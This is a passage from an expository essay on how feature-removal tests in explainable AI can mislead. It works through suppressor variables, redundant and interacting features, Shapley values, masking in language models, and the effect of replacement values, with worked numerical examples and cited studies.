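In the simplest case the second channel records the disturbance perfectly. Wilming and colleagues allow the two channels to have different disturbances that are only partly related:

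x1 = y + η1

x2 = η2

The target y is again 1 or −1 with equal probability. The disturbances η1 and η2 are normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviations s1 and s2, and correlation c, and both are independent of y. In the simplest case, s1, s2 and c all equal 1.

The best estimate of η1 that anyone can make from x2 is (c·s1/s2)·x2, so the best model subtracts this amount from x1. Wilming and colleagues scale the two weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives

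w1 = α

w2 = −α·c·s1/s2

α = 1/√(1 + (c·s1/s2)²)

The model predicts the sign of w1·x1 + w2·x2. Unless the two disturbances are uncorrelated, it gives x2 a weight other than zero.

Wilming and colleagues define the loss as the squared difference between y and this weighted sum. Their version of pixel flipping removes a feature by setting its weight to zero, which for this model is the same as setting the feature to zero. The noise in the output has variance α²s1² without x2 and α²s1²(1 − c²) with it, because the subtraction removes a fraction c² of the variance. The part of the output that comes from y is α·y in both cases, so removing the suppressor raises the loss by exactly the difference in noise variance, α²c²s1², which is the suppressor's score.

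Permuting x2 doubles this score. The shuffled x2 no longer cancels any noise, which adds α²c²s1² to the error, and it introduces noise of its own with the same variance.

| Test | Score of the suppressor x2 | Score of the informative feature x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | α²c²s1² | 2α − α² + α²s1²(2c² − 1) |
| Permutation | 2α²c²s1² | 2α + 2α²c²s1² |

For example, let c = 0.8, s1² = 0.8 and s2² = 0.5. Then (c·s1/s2)² = 0.64 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.024, so α² = 1/2.024 = 0.494 and α = 0.703. Pixel flipping gives the suppressor a score of 0.494 × 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.25 and the informative feature a score of 1.02. Permutation gives them 0.51 and 1.91. On both tests, the suppressor scores about a quarter as high as the only feature that carries information about the target.

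These proportions mean little because they depend on the scale of the weights. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the squared error. If w1 is 1 instead of 0.703, the pixel-flipping scores become 0.51 for the suppressor and 1.22 for x1, so the suppressor gets more than 40% as much credit as x1. Accuracy avoids this problem because it depends only on the sign of the output. With the same settings, the model is right 97% of the time with both features, 87% with x2 set to zero and 81% with x2 shuffled.

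The derivation also assumes a linear model, whereas people mostly want explanations of non-linear ones. Only the formulas depend on this assumption, not the drop itself. Once x2 is blank or random, the model's prediction can draw only on x1, so it cannot be better on average than the best possible prediction from x1 alone. If the original model did better than that, removing x2 must make it worse, whether or not it is linear.

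Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) report in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* that suppressors also receive false credit in general additive models. These more flexible models add up a separate curve for each feature and are often considered easy to interpret.

Treating x2 as perfectly independent of the target is also an idealisation. Wilming and colleagues do not expect this of every real suppressor, and they concede that if x2 contains a little of the signal, its correct score is unclear.

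### How the test rewards credit for a suppressor

An attribution that credits x2 agrees with the omission test, and one that doesn't can score lower on it. For example, we can add to the simplest case a third feature, x3, which equals y plus a new disturbance with a standard deviation of 2. On its own, x3 predicts y with 69% accuracy, but the model still calculates x1 − x2 and ignores x3 because x1 − x2 already predicts y perfectly.

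Suppose one attribution ranks the features by how much the model depends on them, giving the order x1, x2, x3. Another ranks them by how informative they are about the target, giving x1, x3, x2. If we replace the missing features with zeros, the two rankings give these insertion curves for accuracy.

| Features restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 50% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
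| x1, x3, x2 | 50% | 84% | 84% | 100% |

The area under the insertion curve is 0.86 for the ranking that puts the suppressor second and 0.81 for the ranking that puts it last, so the attribution that credits the suppressor scores higher. The deletion curve does not distinguish the two rankings, because accuracy falls to 50% as soon as x1 is removed and stays there. The higher-scoring ranking is the right one for a developer who wants to know which columns the model needs, but the wrong one for a scientist looking for signs of y.

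The size of the drop also does not show whether a feature is a suppressor. The same model, x1 − x2, can be applied to data in which x1 = y + e1 and x2 = −y + e2, where e1 and e2 are independent noise terms with standard deviation 1. Each feature alone now predicts y with 84% accuracy, and together they reach 92%. Setting x2 to zero therefore lowers accuracy by 8 points. In the original data, where x2 is uninformative, the same operation caused a drop of 16 points, twice as large. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights can cancel noise in one dataset and combine separate evidence in another, so nobody can interpret the weights without knowing how the features are related.

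Like the omission test, many attribution methods give credit to features that carry no information about the target. Wilming and colleagues found that gradients, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor, x2, a nonzero score in the two-feature model. If one of these methods does well on an omission test, that is not evidence that x2 is informative, because both the method and the test would give x2 credit even if it were uninformative.

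An omission test can still rank features correctly when a model's weights do not. In an example from the 2013 paper by Haufe and colleagues, the best linear model gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the target, and adding the other channel raises the correlation of the model's output to 0.92. Anyone who reads the weights as importance scores will rank the channels in the wrong order. For the distributions in that example, setting the uninformative channel to zero lowers accuracy from 99% to 93%, while setting the informative one to zero lowers it to 50%. The omission test therefore ranks the channels correctly, although it still assigns some importance to the uninformative one.

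### What readers may wrongly conclude

Mistaking a helpful feature for one that carries information about the target could do harm when the feature is a protected attribute such as race or sex. Suppose an employer predicts job performance from a written test that uses vocabulary unfamiliar to one group of applicants, so that they score 10 points lower than equally able applicants from other groups. Group membership is unrelated to ability. A good model adds the 10 points back, so it needs each applicant's group as an input. Removing the group column therefore lowers accuracy, and group membership counts as important in an omission test.

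An auditor might conclude that the model discriminates against the group and order the employer to delete the column. A new model would then have to rely on the raw test score and would underrate the group's members, creating the dependence on group membership that the auditor wanted to prevent. In the simplest case, the output of x1 − x2 has a correlation of 0 with d, but the output of the best model without x2 has a correlation of 0.71 with d.

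Haufe and colleagues describe this possibility for hiring. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, argue that a model that predicts reoffending may be generally desirable if it includes race or sex only to remove their influence. But a high importance score does not show that the model uses the attribute in this harmless way. A model may also give a group lower scores because past managers rated its members unfairly, and removing the group column would then make the model less accurate at predicting those ratings. An auditor needs to know which of these is happening but cannot determine it from the size of the drop.

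Watermarks in photographs pose a similar problem. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to some of the pictures. They measured performance by the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture. In one version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had the watermark, and the networks learned to rely on it. They scored 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common for both animals.

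In another version, half of the training pictures of each animal had the watermark. These networks scored 0.89 both on pictures with the same mix and on pictures without watermarks. The watermark may still have been a suppressor, since a network may need to subtract it to recover the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues argue that "correcting" such a network would be unnecessary and could make it worse. A developer who sees only that the watermark is important cannot tell whether the network needs correcting.

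In medicine, such features could lead someone to treat the wrong thing. Haufe and colleagues (2013) describe a hypothetical surgeon who decides where to cut by looking at a classifier's weights. The surgeon could mistake a location that only cancels noise for the source of a brain function, and overlook the real source. An omission test would not prevent the first error, because removing the noise channel does make the classifier worse. In the diabetes example, a reader who learns that breakfast is important to the diagnosis and that larger breakfasts lower the predicted risk might conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

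A scientist could form a false hypothesis in the same way. Suppose a classifier distinguishes brain activity after a stimulus from activity at rest, and each recording also includes an earlier period, before any stimulus. Activity varies between recordings for unrelated reasons, so the classifier subtracts the earlier level from the later one. Removing the earlier period then lowers accuracy. Someone who takes this drop as evidence that the earlier period carries information about the stimulus might conclude that the brain responds to the stimulus before it happens.

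It is hard to say how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a study that predicts people's choices from brain recordings, reports that classifiers often give weight to places with no relevant signal to cancel correlated noise. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, are less pessimistic. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient and added an artificial signal to some of the electrodes, varying the signal's strength and how many electrodes carried it. They trained two kinds of linear classifier to detect the signal and checked whether electrodes without it received high weights.

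Such electrodes rarely appeared among the ten highest-ranked, especially when the signal was strong or present in many electrodes. This fits Wilming and colleagues' formula, in which the suppressor's score shrinks as the informative feature becomes less noisy. The result is reassuring for clean recordings, but it comes from one patient and concerns weights, and an omission test may give different results. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also caution that it is not straightforward to work out how strong or widespread the signal is in a real dataset.

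### Does the model use the suppressor?

A good reply to all of this is that the model x1 − x2 does use x2. Its formula contains x2, changing x2 changes the output, and removing x2 makes the predictions worse. A drop in an omission test therefore correctly shows that the model uses x2. If a reader then infers that x2 is evidence about y, the mistake is in that inference, not in the test.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) provide the clearest basis for this reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers entered into an algorithm. The entered numbers cause the algorithm's output, however the true features are causally related. To explain the output, one can change one entered number and leave the others alone, even if the corresponding features would never change separately in the world.

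Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. For a rejected loan applicant, they favour explaining the bank's model. They trained a model to predict default on real loans, and compared scores that treat inputs as separately changeable with scores that account for correlations between inputs. They then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the scores that treat inputs separately. This is a form of omission test, so it was likely to favour scores that are also based on changing inputs separately. It does show that those scores better predict how the model responds to edited inputs.

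In their other example, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model to predict it. The scores that take account of correlations found more of the 40 genes. They conclude that someone searching for biological mechanisms should prefer explanations that are true to the data. However, Wilming and colleagues show that these scores also give credit to x2, so switching to them does not solve the problem for suppressors.

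The reply is right about changes to the model's input. Changing x2 in the world instead can test whether the reply also covers what people mean by "the model's decision depends on x2". In the diabetes example, suppose a patient ate 30 units of carbohydrates and has a glucose reading of 125. A clerk might mistakenly enter 80 units, or the patient might really have eaten 80, which would have raised glucose by 0.4 × 50 = 20 points.

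| Case | Carbohydrates entered | Glucose entered | Predicted probability of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original breakfast | 30 | 125 | 81% |
| Clerk's error | 80 | 125 | 0.1% |
| Larger breakfast | 80 | 145 | 81% |

The clerk's error reverses the diagnosis, but the larger breakfast does not change it, because the model uses carbohydrates to correct for the effect of breakfast. Telling the patient that breakfast was important to the result would describe the calculation accurately, but it would wrongly suggest that eating a different breakfast would have changed the diagnosis.

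The simplest case shows the same contrast in accuracy. If an experimenter sets x2 to zero at the model's input, accuracy falls to 84%. If the experimenter instead eliminates the disturbance d itself, x1 equals y and accuracy stays at 100%. The model receives x2 = 0 in both cases, but only in the first does x1 still contain the noise that the model uses x2 to cancel.

Haufe and colleagues' case of offsetting changes follows the same pattern, and they cite it to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature or base its decision on it. The word "use" still fits, since the output is independent of x2 only because the model does something with x2. But the cancellation means that "the model uses x2" and "x2 influences the model's decisions" can be different claims, and a patient, an applicant or an auditor often cares about the second.

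The omission test is the relevant one when an input can fail by itself. Suppose x2 comes from an electrode that records the heartbeat. If its wire comes loose and it reads zero, the heartbeat remains in x1 and accuracy falls to 84%, the same as in the test. An engineer deciding which electrodes need a backup should therefore count x2 as important. A doctor who wants to know whether x2 is a sign of the condition has to compare x2 with the target directly. This is the idea behind the statistical association property, which requires that a feature score as important only if it is associated with the target.

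## Redundant and interacting features

Removing a suppressor lowers performance even though the feature carries no information about the target. A model can also use a feature that predicts the target perfectly and perform just as well without it, because another feature carries the same information.

### Two copies of one feature

Suppose the bank's table lists each borrower's debt twice, once in euros and once in dollars. In the simplest version, x1 and x2 both equal y, which is again 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model predicts the sign of x1 + x2.

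| Features left | x1 + x2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 2y | 100% |
| x1, with x2 set to zero | y | 100% |
| x2, with x1 set to zero | y | 100% |
| neither | 0 | 50% |

Removing either copy does not lower performance, but removing both reduces it to chance. Applied to one feature at a time, the omission-based definition gives both copies an importance of 0, the same score as a column the model does not use. Someone who deleted every column with a score of 0 would therefore delete both copies. Premise 2, that removing a feature lowers performance if the model relies on it, is false here even though nothing is wrong with the model.

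Shuffling x2 instead of setting it to zero does lower accuracy, to 75%. The shuffled value contradicts x1 half of the time, and the sum is then zero, so the model predicts at random. But accuracy drops only because two copies can cancel out. With three copies, the two intact ones always outweigh the shuffled one, and accuracy stays at 100%.

### Two stones and one bottle

Philosophers face the same problem with causes. In 1973, David Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. An omission test checks the second condition, with a feature as C and the model's performance as E.

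Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to show how this can go wrong in research on neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw stones at a bottle, both stones hit it at the same time, and it shatters. Either stone alone would have broken the bottle, so the shattering depends on neither throw, and it seems that neither caused it. This is overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that would each have been enough. Two copies of a feature overdetermine a prediction in the same way.

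In a related case, preemption, one cause produces an effect before another can. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* describes an example in which Suzy throws harder and breaks a window, and Billy's stone flies through the empty frame a moment later. Suzy broke the window, but Billy's stone would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

If a model has a backup for a feature, removing that feature may not change the output, even when the model was using it. Suppose a bank's program takes a borrower's income from a tax record, and uses the borrower's own statement only if the record is missing. If the two figures agree, blanking either one changes nothing, although only the tax record determined the output. Mueller notes that researchers have found backups inside language models. When they disable certain attention heads, which are components that pass information between words, other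 heads take over.

Defenders of the counterfactual theory have several replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis himself revised the theory fairly radically because of doubts about preemption. In the later version, a cause influences whether, when or how the effect happens. A lighter stone from Suzy would have broken the window differently, while a lighter stone from Billy would have changed nothing.

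This suggests changing a feature's value instead of deleting it, and examining the output closely. In the bank's program, the output changes when the figure in the tax record changes but not when the figure in the borrower's statement does, which correctly identifies the tax record as the one the program uses. With two copies, setting x1 to zero halves the sum from 2y to y, even though no prediction changes.

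Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead hold some facts fixed while they remove a cause. If we hold fixed that Billy's stone never touched the window, then without Suzy's throw the window stays whole. The equivalent for two copies is to blank x2 first; blanking x1 then lowers performance by 50 points. Critics reply that the answer can depend on how one describes the situation. In an example from ILLC's *Responses to overdetermination* (2024), a set of course slides, a railway switch sends a train down one of two tracks that both lead to the station. Whether the switch counts as a cause of the train's arrival depends on whether the description represents the tracks with one variable or two. Andreas and Guenther (2022) object more generally that the strategy counterfactual accounts use to handle overdetermination and preemption gives wrong results for switches.

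Hall concludes in *Two Concepts of Causation* that there are two kinds of causation: dependence, which Lewis defined, and production, in which one event brings about another. If Suzy's rock breaks a window that Billy's rock would otherwise have broken, her throw produced the breaking, although the breaking did not depend on it. An omission test can detect only dependence, but people who ask what a model used often mean production.

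Mueller keeps the counterfactual theory because a researcher can change any part of a neural network and run it again, whereas outside a laboratory it is often impossible to find out what would have happened otherwise. However, there are too many combinations of changes to test them all.

### Exclusive-or

Removing one feature at a time can also overstate importance. Let x1 and x2 be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. A model that outputs −x1·x2 is always right. Setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so the prediction becomes a random guess and accuracy falls by 50 percentage points. The two drops add up to 100 points, but the model is only 50 points better than guessing. Neither feature alone is informative about y, so exclusive-or is also a difficult case for the statistical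 association property.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the sentence's classification from positive to negative. Methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" credit for the positive result, although neither word is positive by itself and the compliment comes from their combination.

### Why the order of removal matters

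When features overlap or interact, the drop at each step of a deletion curve depends on which features have already been removed. If two features are copies of each other, performance stays the same after the first removal and drops by 50 points after the second, whichever copy is removed first. If the correct output is the exclusive-or of two features, the first removal causes the whole 50-point drop and the second causes none.

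With more features, the order of removal can change the score of the whole curve. Suppose a photograph shows two goldfish, A and B, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.90 when the head and tail of the same fish are both visible, and 0.10 otherwise.

| Order of removal | 0 removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, tail A, head B, tail B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
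| Head A, head B, tail A, tail B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The second order scores better because it removes part of both fish before removing all of either. Yet all four patches play the same role, so a correct attribution should give them equal scores. The result then depends on how someone breaks the tie.

The other order scores better on insertion. Restoring head A and then tail A brings the probability to 0.90 after two steps, for an area of 0.60, while restoring the two heads first takes three steps, for an area of 0.40.

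### Shapley values

A natural solution is to average over all the orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed such an average in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a group among its members, and it is now one of the most common attributions. Write d for the number of features and v(S) for the model's accuracy when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

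where |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The last bracket is the gain from adding i to S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Two features have only two orders, so the formula becomes

φ(1) = ½[v(x1) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(x1 and x2) − v(x2)]

The first bracket is the accuracy x1 adds to an empty input. The second is the accuracy the full input loses without x1, which is the score from an ordinary omission test. For two copies, φ(1) = ½(100 − 50) + ½(100 − 100) = 25. For exclusive-or, φ(1) = ½(50 − 50) + ½(100 − 50) = 25. The table also includes the suppressor example, in which x1 = y + d, x2 = d and the model calculates x1 − x2. All numbers are percentage points of accuracy, and removed features are replaced with zero.

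| Example | Feature | Gain when added to nothing | Loss when removed from everything | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | x1 or x2 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Exclusive-or | x1 or x2 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Suppressor | x1 | 34 | 50 | 42 |
| Suppressor | x2 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

In each example, the Shapley values of the two features add up to 50, the amount by which the full model beats guessing. This corrects the totals of 0 for the copies and 100 for exclusive-or.

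However, two copies of a feature get the same scores as two features combined by exclusive-or. An engineer can drop one of the copies without hurting performance, but dropping one of the exclusive-or features makes the model useless. A score of 25 doesn't show which case applies. Two features also get these scores when one is a backup for the other, because either alone is enough for the model. The unused backup therefore gets as much credit as the feature that determined the output.

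The suppressor also keeps some credit, 8 points with zeros as the replacement and 12 with shuffling, but this depends on which v is averaged. Wilming and colleagues show that the suppressor's Shapley value is exactly zero if v(S) is the sum, over the features in S, of each feature's weight times its correlation with the target. A suppressor has no such correlation, so it adds nothing to any set, and the false credit disappears because of this choice of v rather than the averaging over sets.

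*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) discusses the same ambiguity for a beer review in which "tastes" and either "good" or "refreshing" are enough for a positive prediction. "Good" and "refreshing" get equal Shapley values, which do not show how the words combine. If the output is 1 when either pair is present and 0 otherwise, the values are 2/3 for "tastes" and 1/6 for each of the other words. A different model could output 0.5 when "tastes" appears with at most one of the adjectives, 1 when all three words are present, and 0 otherwise. Its Shapley values would be the same, even though "tastes" and one adjective are no longer enough for an output of 1.

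Scoring pairs as well as single features can distinguish such cases. A simple interaction score is v(x1 and x2) − v(x1) − v(x2) + v(nothing), which is −50 for the two copies and +50 for exclusive-or. Kang and colleagues used a related score on a model that described a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball". The dog and the ball had a positive interaction, since they contributed more together than the sum of what each contributed separately. Different parts of the dog had negative interactions, which indicates redundancy.

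### Adding features as well as removing them

The two columns that the Shapley value averages distinguish the copies from the exclusive-or features. Adding a copy to an empty input raises performance by 50 points, but removing it from the full input changes nothing. An exclusive-or feature adds nothing to an empty input, but removing it from the full input lowers performance by 50 points. Reporting both numbers is therefore more informative than reporting their average.

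*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the connections inside a network. One test runs the network on a normal text and replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from an altered text, which is a form of removal. The other runs it on the altered text and restores the normal signal on one connection. Removal finds every input to a component that needs all of them, but none when any one input is enough. Restoring one input at a time does the reverse. If the inputs add up, both tests find them all.

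They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". When any one of several connections was enough, removing one changed the output very little. This result was partly guaranteed, because they had identified these connections as ones that removal failed to find. Removing two additive connections changed the output much more than removing one, which is more informative because the classification did not guarantee it.

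Chen, Yang and colleagues also found that searches based only on removal gave unstable results. If a search goes through the connections in turn and discards each one that seems unnecessary, it discards the first of two interchangeable connections and keeps the second, so the result depends on where the search starts. They repeated such a search with 30 random seeds, keeping 5,000 connections each time. On average, two runs differed in 127 more places than two runs of a search that used both removal and restoration.

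The two tests still miss some structures. In the photograph with two goldfish, removing a single patch from the full picture has no effect, and neither does adding one to an empty picture. Each patch has a Shapley value of 0.20 because Shapley values also include the sets of patches between empty and full. An experimenter has to test groups of patches to discover that they work in pairs.

### Removing groups

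Removing both copies together shows that the model needs at least one of them, but it is hard to know which features to group. An image divided into 49 patches has 1,176 pairs of patches, 18,424 triples, and about 563 trillion possible sets of any size. Testing every set at 1,000 images per second would take about 18,000 years.

Even a complete search could find too many explanations. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler et al., 2023) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the original classification. Its example is a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green. For an entirely green image, any half of the pixels is an explanation, so an image of only 20 pixels has 184,756 explanations.

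Researchers therefore use shortcuts. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) remove features one at a time, always choosing the one that matters least given what is left. They then put features back, starting with the last one removed, until the model makes the original decision again. This gives one sufficient set, which they mask before repeating the search on the remaining features. In one beer review, they found three non-overlapping sets of words, each enough for the model to predict a positive rating for aroma.

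Their method tells apart the two cases that Shapley values fail to distinguish. It returns two sets of one feature each for the copies and one set of two features for exclusive-or. But the sets cannot overlap, so after finding the set "tastes" and "good", it would miss the set "tastes" and "refreshing".

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of 50,000 photographs into 49 patches and searched for small sufficient sets, meaning sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of the confidence of VGG, an image classifier. In 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. Their broadest search found only one sufficient set in 79% of the photographs, two sets with no patch in common in 15%, and three or four in another 3%. They also report an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per photograph, but these percentages imply an average of about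 1.2. Despite this discrepancy, at least a sixth of the photographs were overdetermined, since one could cover an entire sufficient set and leave another intact. The true share may be higher because the search was not exhaustive.

Kang and colleagues estimate interactions from a limited number of carefully chosen masks. Their method assumes that only a few interactions matter, and they acknowledge that it can fail otherwise. For 100 features and groups of up to five, it needs about 20,000 runs of the model. A later version, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), needs about a tenth as many. That is practical for explaining one important decision, but a lot of computation for a routine check on thousands of inputs.

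### Answers that survive masking

Removing groups of features cannot help when the second source of information is outside the input. Suppose a language model reads a passage that includes the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and then answers a question about the capital. If an experimenter masks the sentence, or even the whole passage, the model can still answer "Paris" because it learned this in training.

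Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this makes tests based on masking unreliable for large language models. They cite cases in which models still predicted a sentiment after researchers removed every word that expressed one, and still answered questions when the input no longer contained the necessary information.

They also consider the opposite reading, that an explanation is wrong if it says certain words produced an answer and the model still gives that answer without them. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar view of attributions to a supplied text. It says the attribution should give no credit to any part of the text if a statement comes from what the model learned in training.

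If masking the sentence about Paris leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the sentence all along. But it may instead have taken the answer from the sentence and used its stored knowledge only once the sentence was gone, which would be a case of preemption. Masking gives the same result in both cases, so a better test is to change the sentence to "The capital of France is Lyon". If the answer changes to "Lyon", the model does use the sentence when it is there. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the sentence, or it may have processed it but given more weight to its stored knowledge.

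### Do effects in real networks add up?

Exact copies and exclusive-or are extreme cases, and removing a single feature may be more informative in real networks. Mueller concedes that when several parts of a network have the same effect, their contributions often add up, so each part makes a measurable difference by itself. In 2024, there was no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were cases of preemption.

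Whether effects add up depends partly on the scale. The model with two copies calculates a sum, so the copies' contributions to it are additive by design, but their effects on accuracy are not. Suppose the model converts the sum into a probability by treating three times the sum as the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). When y is 1, the probability of the correct answer is 99.8% with both copies, 95.3% with one and 50% with neither. Removing the first copy lowers the probability by 4.5 points and removing the second lowers it by 45, but each removal lowers the log-odds by exactly 3. A researcher who removes each copy separately will therefore find an effect on log-odds but none on accuracy.

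Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured log-odds and found that the effects of removals were close to additive. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and removing both had about the same effect as the two single removals added together. A model that gives each sentence a fixed weight predicted the effects of other removals well after being fitted to only 32 random removals. Such a model may suit sentences better than words, because much of the interaction between words happens within a sentence.

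Butler and colleagues found clearer limits to additivity. They masked random parts of inputs from four datasets, three of text and one of images with captions, and compared how well an additive model and a model with interactions predicted the output. Including interactions improved the predictions by about 15% to 25% on average. More data helped the model with interactions, but the additive model stopped improving.

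They also report that large interactions usually come with large effects from smaller groups of the same features. On 20 examples, more than 80% of the smaller groups they checked also had effects that were among the strongest. This is evidence that pure exclusive-or, in which the pair matters and the single features do not, is uncommon in language models, but it is not evidence against redundancy. When either of two features is enough, each has a clear effect on average over random masks because the other is often missing, but removing just one from the complete input changes nothing.

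The number and size of sufficient sets can also depend on the type of network. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, searched for sufficient sets of patches in 5,000 photographs. They found an average of 11.0 sets per image, with 5.9 patches each, for one convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and 8.9 sets with 8.0 patches each for Swin-T, a transformer.

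They then removed patches from these sets and counted the smaller sets that kept at least half of the original confidence. They found 569 per image for the convolutional network and 7,268 for Swin-T. Part of this gap arises because eight patches have four times as many subsets as six. The rest suggests that the transformer loses confidence gradually as patches are removed, while the convolutional network more often depends on having one of several complete combinations. Removing a single patch should therefore be a better test of reliance for the transformer, and anyone comparing the two networks this way could mistake the convolutional network's redundancy for a lack of reliance.

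In GPT-2 small, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that additive connections contributed much more to the output than the other two types. They found nearly equal numbers of all three types with one search method, but mostly additive connections with another.

Mueller argues that the missed cases matter even if most effects are additive. Networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and removing one part at a time would then consistently miss the more redundant kinds. Researchers also usually count a part as important only if its effect exceeds some threshold. When many parts contribute to the same function, each part's effect can be measurable but still fall below that threshold.

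## What replaces a removed feature

The argument for omission tests also depends on premise 4, that removing a feature changes nothing else. This premise is false for a model with a fixed number of inputs, because the model cannot run with an input missing. The feature has to be replaced with something, so the resulting drop in performance combines the effect of losing the feature's information with the effect of the substitute.

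### Lost information and the effect of the substitute

The simplest suppressor example separates the effect of losing a feature's information from the effect of the value that replaces it. The features are x1 = y + d and x2 = d, and the model calculates x1 − x2, which is always right. No model can predict y from x1 alone with more than 84% accuracy, so the lost information accounts for 16 points of any drop after x2 is removed. The rest comes from the value the experimenter substitutes for x2.

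| Replacement for x2 | Accuracy | Drop in points | Due to lost information | Due to the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 84% | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Shuffled values | 76% | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| The constant 3 | 51% | 49 | 16 | 33 |

All three rules remove the same information. The constant 3 causes the largest drop because the model then subtracts 3 from every x1 and almost always predicts −1. An experimenter can produce any drop from 16 points to nearly 50 by choosing the constant.

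For a real network, nobody knows the best possible accuracy without the feature, so nobody can split the drop like this. Training a new model on the reduced data would give an estimate, but the new model may work differently from the one under study.

The substitute can also change which feature looks more important. Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of euros to three times their years in the job. An applicant earns 50,000 euros and has been in the job for 10 years. Replacing each figure with zero lowers the score by 50 for income and 30 for years in the job, so income looks more important. If the average borrower earns 45,000 euros and has 5 years in the job, replacing each figure with the average lowers the score by 5 for income and 15 for years in the job, so years in the job looks more important. Both rankings are calculated correctly, but the first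 compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing and has just started work, and the second with an average borrower.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) derive a similar result for linear models in general. If the test replaces features with zeros, the attributions with the best deletion scores include occlusion, *RISE* and Integrated Gradients. If it adds random noise to the features, the best scores go to the gradient and a smoothed version of it. Zeroing a feature changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, whereas adding noise changes it by the weight times the noise, regardless of the feature's value.

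### Common replacement rules

An image classifier processes a black or grey patch in a photograph as another shape, not as the gap a person would see, unless it has been trained to treat the patch as missing. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring over segments of an image: six fixed colours, a random colour for each segment, and each segment's own average colour. The average colour hid the content least effectively, especially when the image had many small segments, because the result is then a coarse mosaic of the original in which a goldfish is still an orange blob. A filling that blends in can therefore leave much of the information in place.

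Text offers more choices, and Hase and colleagues compared five rules on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that can be adapted to particular tasks. The rules were to delete a word, replace it with a mask token, set its internal representation to zero, make the network's attention mechanism skip it, or average the model's predictions over words that are likely in that position according to a language model. The researchers trained ten copies of each model on each of two datasets and measured accuracy with the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words removed under every rule.

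Mask tokens and skipping did best. Zeroing was up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens, and averaging over likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule. Hase and colleagues use accuracy to measure how familiar the altered inputs are to the model, but the result for likely words suggests that accuracy can also fall because the replacement words add false evidence. If "the acting is superb" becomes "the acting is terrible", the sentence is still natural, but the model will misclassify the review.

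Shuffling a column in a table keeps its values realistic but can create impossible rows. A shuffled debt column may give a borrower with an income of 15,000 euros a debt of two million, which no bank would have lent. The training data contain no such borrower, so the model has to extrapolate. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) makes this objection to permutation importance. It also proves that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the average rise in squared error after shuffling depends only on the feature's weight and spread. Impossible rows don't distort this result, because a linear model extends the same straight line beyond its data. A more flexible model's predictions may be arbitrary outside its training data.

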